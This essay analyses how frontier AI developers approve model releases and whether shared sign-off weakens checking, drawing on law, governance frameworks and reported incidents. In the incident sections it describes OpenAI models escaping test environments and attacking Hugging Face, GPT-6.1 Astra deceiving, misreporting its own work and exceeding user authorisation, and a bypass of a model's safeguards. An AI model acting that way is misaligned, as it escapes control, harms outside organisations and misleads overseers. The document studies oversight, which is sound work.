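California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law lets them choose who approves the release. Companies that violate it face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

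According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice is more specific about people. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three developers have signed. Signatories must assign responsibility for four functions:

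- Oversight, for example by a committee of the board.
- Ownership of the risks, by the executives who run the relevant part of the business and the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring, by at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run the activities that create the risk.
- Assurance, by someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks that the other arrangements work.

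If OpenAI follows this model, specific executives hold these roles, but its governance framework identifies only companies and a board. That document is a public summary, so the full version may be more specific. The separation in the third function would also prevent one person from being both chief risk officer and head of research.

Even so, the code is weaker than the Senior Managers regime. Developers choose the role-holders and do not have to publish their names, and no regulator can fine an executive under the code for failing to take reasonable steps. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, at up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the provider does not need the Commission's consent to release one.

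Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. By signing, the executives endorsed a general system of controls but did not vouch for any particular model.

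Anthropic has filed to sell its shares to the public. If it is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer would have to personally certify its reports to investors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those reports could include statements about safety, but the executives would not be certifying that a model is safe to release. An executive who knowingly misled investors or officials could be personally liable under ordinary law, but only for the deception.

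The table sorts the parties by their power over a release. The entries for Anthropic's approvers follow its 2025 policy, and those for Google DeepMind follow its February 2025 framework.

| Developer | Approvers, who also accept residual risk | Advisers | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts and evaluators | Board and its Safety and Security Committee; board of OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU |
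| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal and external reviewers | Board; Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils | Staff who prepare the plans and safety cases; outside evaluators | AGI Safety Council, which can also be an approver |

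## Does shared sign-off on AI releases lead each party to rely on the others?

The parties to an AI release depend on one another's work, but public evidence does not show that any of them checks less carefully as a result. None of the experiments on loafing described above studied a committee that approves AI models. The remaining evidence is weaker, and consists of whether the conditions for loafing are present and what happened in a few cases that became public. In most of those cases, somebody bypassed, misreported or overruled a check. Loafing could still be common, because it rarely leaves a document or a complaint.

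### Where loafing is most likely

People in the experiments put in the least effort when nobody could evaluate their individual work, when they could see a reliable colleague's verdict, or when their task duplicated someone else's. The table applies these conditions to OpenAI's published procedure. Its entries are inferences from the written rules, since outsiders have not observed the people who follow the procedure at work.

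| Party | Could someone judge its own work? | Does it see earlier verdicts? | Does it repeat another party's check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who test the model | Probably, inside the company | No, they go first | Seldom |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, if they publish | Sometimes | Partly |
| Safety Advisory Group | As a group, but not member by member | Yes, the staff's reports | Seldom, since it judges whether the evidence is enough |
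| Chief executive or designee | Yes | Yes, the group's recommendation | No |
| Board's safety committee | Not when it takes no action | Yes | Partly |

The Safety Advisory Group looks the most likely to rely on others' work. Its members read a finished report that already contains their colleagues' conclusions, and outsiders can't tell which member spotted which problem. If nearly all the reports are sound, members may also come to expect the next one to be sound, as the students who checked circuit boards after a robot had checked them may have done.

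The board's committee has a different weakness, because it lets a release through by doing nothing. A signature at least shows that someone handled the form, but an outsider cannot tell whether a silent committee read everything and agreed or never opened the file.

The staff who run the tests have no earlier verdict to rely on, and they know that the group will read their results. In Cymek's experiments, people who expected a colleague to see their marks did not reduce their effort. But the early-career nurses who checked first in a pair did worse, so going first does not guarantee a good check.

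Unlike the paired senders in Behnk's game, the chief executive approves a release alone, so he can be expected to feel fully responsible for it. His advisers, however, may weaken that feeling. Anthropic's 2025 procedure was closer to the paired senders because two people made the final decision.

The third condition, duplicated work, mostly doesn't hold. Measuring whether a model can help make a weapon and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable are different jobs, done by different people. This should reduce loafing, because each contribution is hard to replace, but it also means most checks are done only once. If the testers ask the wrong question, the advisory group will get a reassuring answer to that question. A release chain like this is therefore more likely to fail because each party thinks a task belongs to another, as happened with the Hyatt Regency connection, than because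 two people skim the same page, as in a failed double check.

Outside evaluators are the main exception, since some of their tests overlap with the developer's own. The developer might test less because it knows an evaluator such as METR will test too, and the evaluator might skip whatever the developer seems to have covered. Both choices can be sensible if each side knows exactly what the other did.

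### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI share a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, and that the board reviews models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or later use in products. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through Bing in 2022 without the board's clearance. The article summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

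Microsoft bypassed the board, so the case offers little evidence of how carefully the board's members checked anything. The procedure required the board's consent, but Microsoft could switch the model on without it. The case would involve diffusion of responsibility if Microsoft's staff had assumed that somebody else had cleared the test, but that seems unlikely if OpenAI had told Microsoft not to go ahead.

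One level up, OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive, Altman, to tell them about such problems. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account of how one director, McCauley, found out about one. As she left a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Directors who expect to hear bad news in briefings have little reason to look for it, and McCauley had no obvious sign of trouble until the employee spoke.

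Microsoft has also written that it and OpenAI used the review process for GPT-4. Both accounts can be true, because the board could have reviewed the model at another time. But someone who knew only that the board had reviewed GPT-4 would wrongly assume that the review came before the public first used the model. To rely on a check safely, a party needs to know when it took place and which use it covered.

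### Approvals reported second-hand

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article about an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders.

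This case bears more directly on reliance than the others here. The directors could not redo the technical review, so they needed to know whether the reviewers had approved, and they got the answer from the person whose plans the review was meant to test. A director who trusted that answer would have been misled equally by an honest mistake or a lie. The case shows how easily the directors could have been wrong to believe that a safety board had already looked, and that a director could discover the error. It does not show that this belief made them look less carefully.

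People can also assume that someone who was informed has agreed. In another episode that thezvi quotes from the New Yorker, Altman told staff that safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for a chip venture. Jan Leike, who had been appointed to co-lead one of those teams, wrote to urge him not to falsely suggest that they had approved it. This episode didn't involve a model release, but the same mistake could happen in any release chain, where "the evaluators have seen it" may reach the final approver as "the evaluators are happy with it".

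### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in Business Standard, says executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

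On this account, the executives put the schedule first when two people had just told them that the check was weak, so they were not relying on it. The episode resembles the *Challenger* conference call more than a loafing experiment, although the account rests on the word of the two employees and on messages that the newspaper saw.

The report does not identify who was supposed to secure the test environments, which matters a great deal for judging whether the parties relied on one another. The engineers who built the environment, the researchers who ran the tests and the staff who monitored the models could each have thought that another group was doing it. If a developer hires an outside firm to run a cyber test, the developer may assume that the firm has sealed off the environment, while the firm may assume that the developer is watching its own model. The model could then reach a real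 company even if both did their own part well.

An investigator could tell these explanations apart by checking whether a document assigned someone to confirm, before the test began, that the model could not get out. If it did and the assigned team skipped the check, the team was careless, overworked, or relying on someone else. If no such document was ever written, the procedure was at fault.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

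On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Researchers had flagged its behaviour during internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

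The case is good evidence that a warning from the people who run the tests can reach whoever decides, and that OpenAI will give up a planned product in response. It is much weaker evidence about the later checks, because a later check can show its value only when an earlier one misses something, and here the first one worked. The outcome would have been the same whether the advisory group and the chief executive examined the results closely or simply accepted them.

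OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, regulators and reporters were watching, and Altman had just joined calls for slower development. Reviewers under that much scrutiny probably read more carefully than they usually would.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but the reports do not identify who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later cited the case to British MPs as evidence that the company "takes safety really seriously", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He said the model "didn't refuse enough", whereas Jain had stressed that it exceeded its authorisation and described its own work poorly. The two explanations are compatible, but a written decision with reasons would have made it unnecessary to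 compare them.

### Is concentrated power the greater danger?

Some critics would say that reliance is the wrong concern because most parties to a release only advise, they answer different questions, and one executive makes the decision. Marcus writes in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that he would not want Altman to decide alone about a model that might enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. On this view, too few people control the decision, so a theory about responsibility spread among many people has little to offer.

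The cases above fit the critics' view better than they fit loafing. Microsoft went ahead without the safety board, executives set aside the employees' warnings, and the directors learned about approvals through the chief executive. In each case, someone with power avoided a check or controlled what others knew about it.

The two boards that are supposed to restrain OpenAI's executives also share most of their members. A non-profit foundation controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and one of the other two, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. If those nine have already considered a release as company directors, they are unlikely to find anything new when they review it as foundation directors, however conscientious they are.

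But the public record probably exaggerates how often the problem is someone in power overruling a warning. An employee whose warning was overruled has a grievance and emails to support it, and reporters can find her. Nobody complains about a reviewer who read 20 pages of a 200-page report because the testers are usually right. She may not realize that she relied on them, just as the students in the seizure experiment denied that other people had affected them. Public scandals will therefore include many overruled warnings and few cases of loafing, whichever is more common.

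Concentrated power can also produce reliance. An executive who decides alone can't run the tests, so he relies on a summary, where errors can go unnoticed. Advisers who know that he may overrule them have less reason to work hard on a recommendation that might not count. Their effort would then drop, as it can when people share a task, but for a different reason. Other advisers may prepare more thoroughly because they expect to have to persuade him.

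Moving the decision to government would not remove the problem of concentration. In June 2026 the United States issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton argues that the order did not come from a systematic evaluation, and the administration later lifted it without explaining why. So someone outside the original chain noticed a fault that everyone in it had missed. This could have happened because the earlier parties shared a blind spot or relied on each other, or because safeguards have many holes and more people were looking.

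### Recording verdicts before seeing anyone else's

The simplest remedy is to hide colleagues' verdicts at first, since the best experimental evidence that people rely on others concerns cases where they can see others' verdicts. A developer could give each member of its advisory group the test results without the staff's conclusions, and ask for a short written verdict before the group meets. This would take each member perhaps an hour. It would also protect a junior member who might otherwise wait to hear what the chair thinks.

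Blinding would not help with errors in the test results, because everyone would still be reading the same ones. It also would not suit the chief executive, who needs the group's recommendation to do his job.

Separate verdicts will produce more disagreement, so the developer needs a rule for settling it. At OpenAI, the group's chair makes its final decisions when needed. The file should keep the individual verdicts alongside the chair's decision, because most of the benefit of separate verdicts is lost if the decision replaces them. The board's committee could similarly record that it has reviewed a release and has no objection, and name the members who read the evidence.

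### One owner of the whole safety judgment

If the greater risk is that no party takes on a task, someone needs to be responsible for the whole process. Without repeating the tests, that person would check what each one covered, which dangers none of them covered, and whether results from an early version of the model still hold for the version being released. In the tests with teams of AI agents, putting one agent in charge of safety worked better than telling all of them to look after it, though the behavior of AI agents is a poor guide to that of executives.

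The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly urges Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. Its reviewers could not tell which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Pending American legislation has the same gap. Under two bills, licensed private auditors would verify developers' safety claims, but Sexton points out that neither bill requires anyone, auditor or official, to determine whether a particular model should be blocked before its public release.

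Making one person the owner of a release decision gives others a new person to rely on. Testers may pass on a doubtful result expecting her to catch the problem, and the company may blame her after a disaster. She needs enough time, access and protection to do the job, and she should not also run the research she is judging. Jared Kaplan would not have met that last condition, because he was both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer. An owner could also become too cautious if she is blamed for bad releases but gets no credit for good ones.

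### Auditing the approvers

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team inside the company that reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's controls work. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance, including its release gates and rules for overriding a control. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. They also judge that governance findings stay current the longest, because decision procedures change less often than models do.

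Governance audits are also the most relevant kind for reliance between parties, because an auditor could evaluate each person's checking. For last year's releases, she could find out which members of the advisory group had opened the full report, what questions they sent back, and how often leadership had departed from their advice. She could also slip a report with a known flaw into the group's queue a few times a year. The share of planted flaws that the group caught would be better evidence of how well it checks than its signatures.

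Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett on how hard it is for auditors to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. If the auditor reports to a board that is close to the chief executive, the audit may change little. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after three releases had already gone through the same flawed procedure. And the other parties may treat the audit as one more reason to relax. The paper compares designs for an audit function but does not test whether having one improves decisions.

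### Publishing dissent

A rule that lets any member of the group attach a signed objection, which the board sees immediately and the public sees later, would make individual judgment visible and so weaken the conditions for loafing. It would also stop the people who run the process from presenting a divided vote as agreement.

An incident from OpenAI's early history illustrates the second point, though it did not concern a model. Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected when the board considered a new corporate structure. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, reported from notes made at the time that he voted against the plan. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this and says several employees recall that he abstained. Written votes signed by each director would have prevented this dispute.

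Publication can also distort what people write. Members who know that journalists will read their objections may object to everything to be safe, or to nothing to keep their jobs. People who must answer to an audience tend to lean towards its known opinions. This pressure would be lower if the board received dissents at once and the public saw them after a delay, with dangerous technical detail removed. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is a modest precedent, since Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to vouch for information.

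### Ending the power to override the advisory group

The Future of Life Institute's index recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The recommendation is their judgment about good governance, and nobody has tested it.

A veto would limit concentrated power, provided that the group holding it is independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who blocks a popular product might not be reappointed, and the veto might never be used. Letting the board, or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose the members would matter at least as much as the veto.

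The effect on reliance is less certain. If the group's consent became binding while leadership still had to agree, both would be responsible for any bad release, and each could rely on the other's review. Leadership might stop asking its own questions because it assumed the group would have refused a bad release.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the group objects to a share *g* of unsafe models, leadership overrides a share *v* of those objections, and leadership on its own stops a share *e* of the unsafe models that the group cleared. The share of unsafe models that reaches the public is then

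*gv* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *e*)

The table uses an invented example in which the group objects to 70% of unsafe models and leadership currently stops 30% of the unsafe models the group clears.

| Arrangement | If leadership overrides 20% of objections | If leadership overrides 5% of objections |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership can override | 35% released | 24.5% released |
| No override, leadership as careful as before | 21% released | 21% released |
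| No override, leadership stops checking for itself | 30% released | 30% released |

If leadership often overrides the group, giving the group a veto helps even if leadership then leaves the whole review to it. If overrides are rare, losing leadership's scrutiny can do more harm than the veto does good. A veto might also lead members to read more closely because their objections would be sure to count, or less boldly because they would be blamed for delaying a product.

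OpenAI could answer part of this question without changing anyone's powers by publishing how often leadership has overridden the group to release a model and how often to block one. It could also let leadership block models the group has cleared but not release models the group has rejected. That would prevent the dangerous kind of override and still give leadership a reason to read the file.
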